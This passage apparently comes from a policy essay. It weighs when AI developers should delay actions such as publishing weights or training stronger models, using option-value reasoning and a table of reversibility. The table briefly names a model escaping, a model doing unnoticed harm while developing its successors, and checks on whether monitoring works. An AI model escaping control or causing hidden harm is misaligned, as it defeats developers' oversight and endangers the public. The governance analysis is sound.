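| Offer a hosted model | Mostly, until they depend on it | Its abilities and many of its faults | Test it, then release it in stages |
| Publish the weights of a dangerous model | No | How people use and misuse a hosted version | Wait, unless an equal model is already public |
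| Use a new model to develop its successors | Perhaps not, if it does unnoticed harm | How it behaves in tests | A short delay for testing |
| Train a more capable model | Yes, unless the model escapes or someone steals it | Whether security and monitoring work | Wait if there is specific work to do |
| Build AI into public services | Less easily each year | Results from a few places | Start small and keep an alternative |

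QOV gives the strongest reason to wait before publishing weights, because the developer can learn from a hosted version first. Users also get many of the model's benefits from the hosted version, so less is lost by waiting. But if an equally capable model is already public, holding back another prevents little additional harm.

For most hosted models, the developer needs a different reason to delay, such as harm that could occur before it withdrew the model. If the remaining uncertainty is about effects on schools or jobs, the developer will learn little from a longer pause and more from a limited, reversible release. Before training a more capable model, a pause is worth more if the developer has specified which tests it will run and which results would stop it from going ahead.
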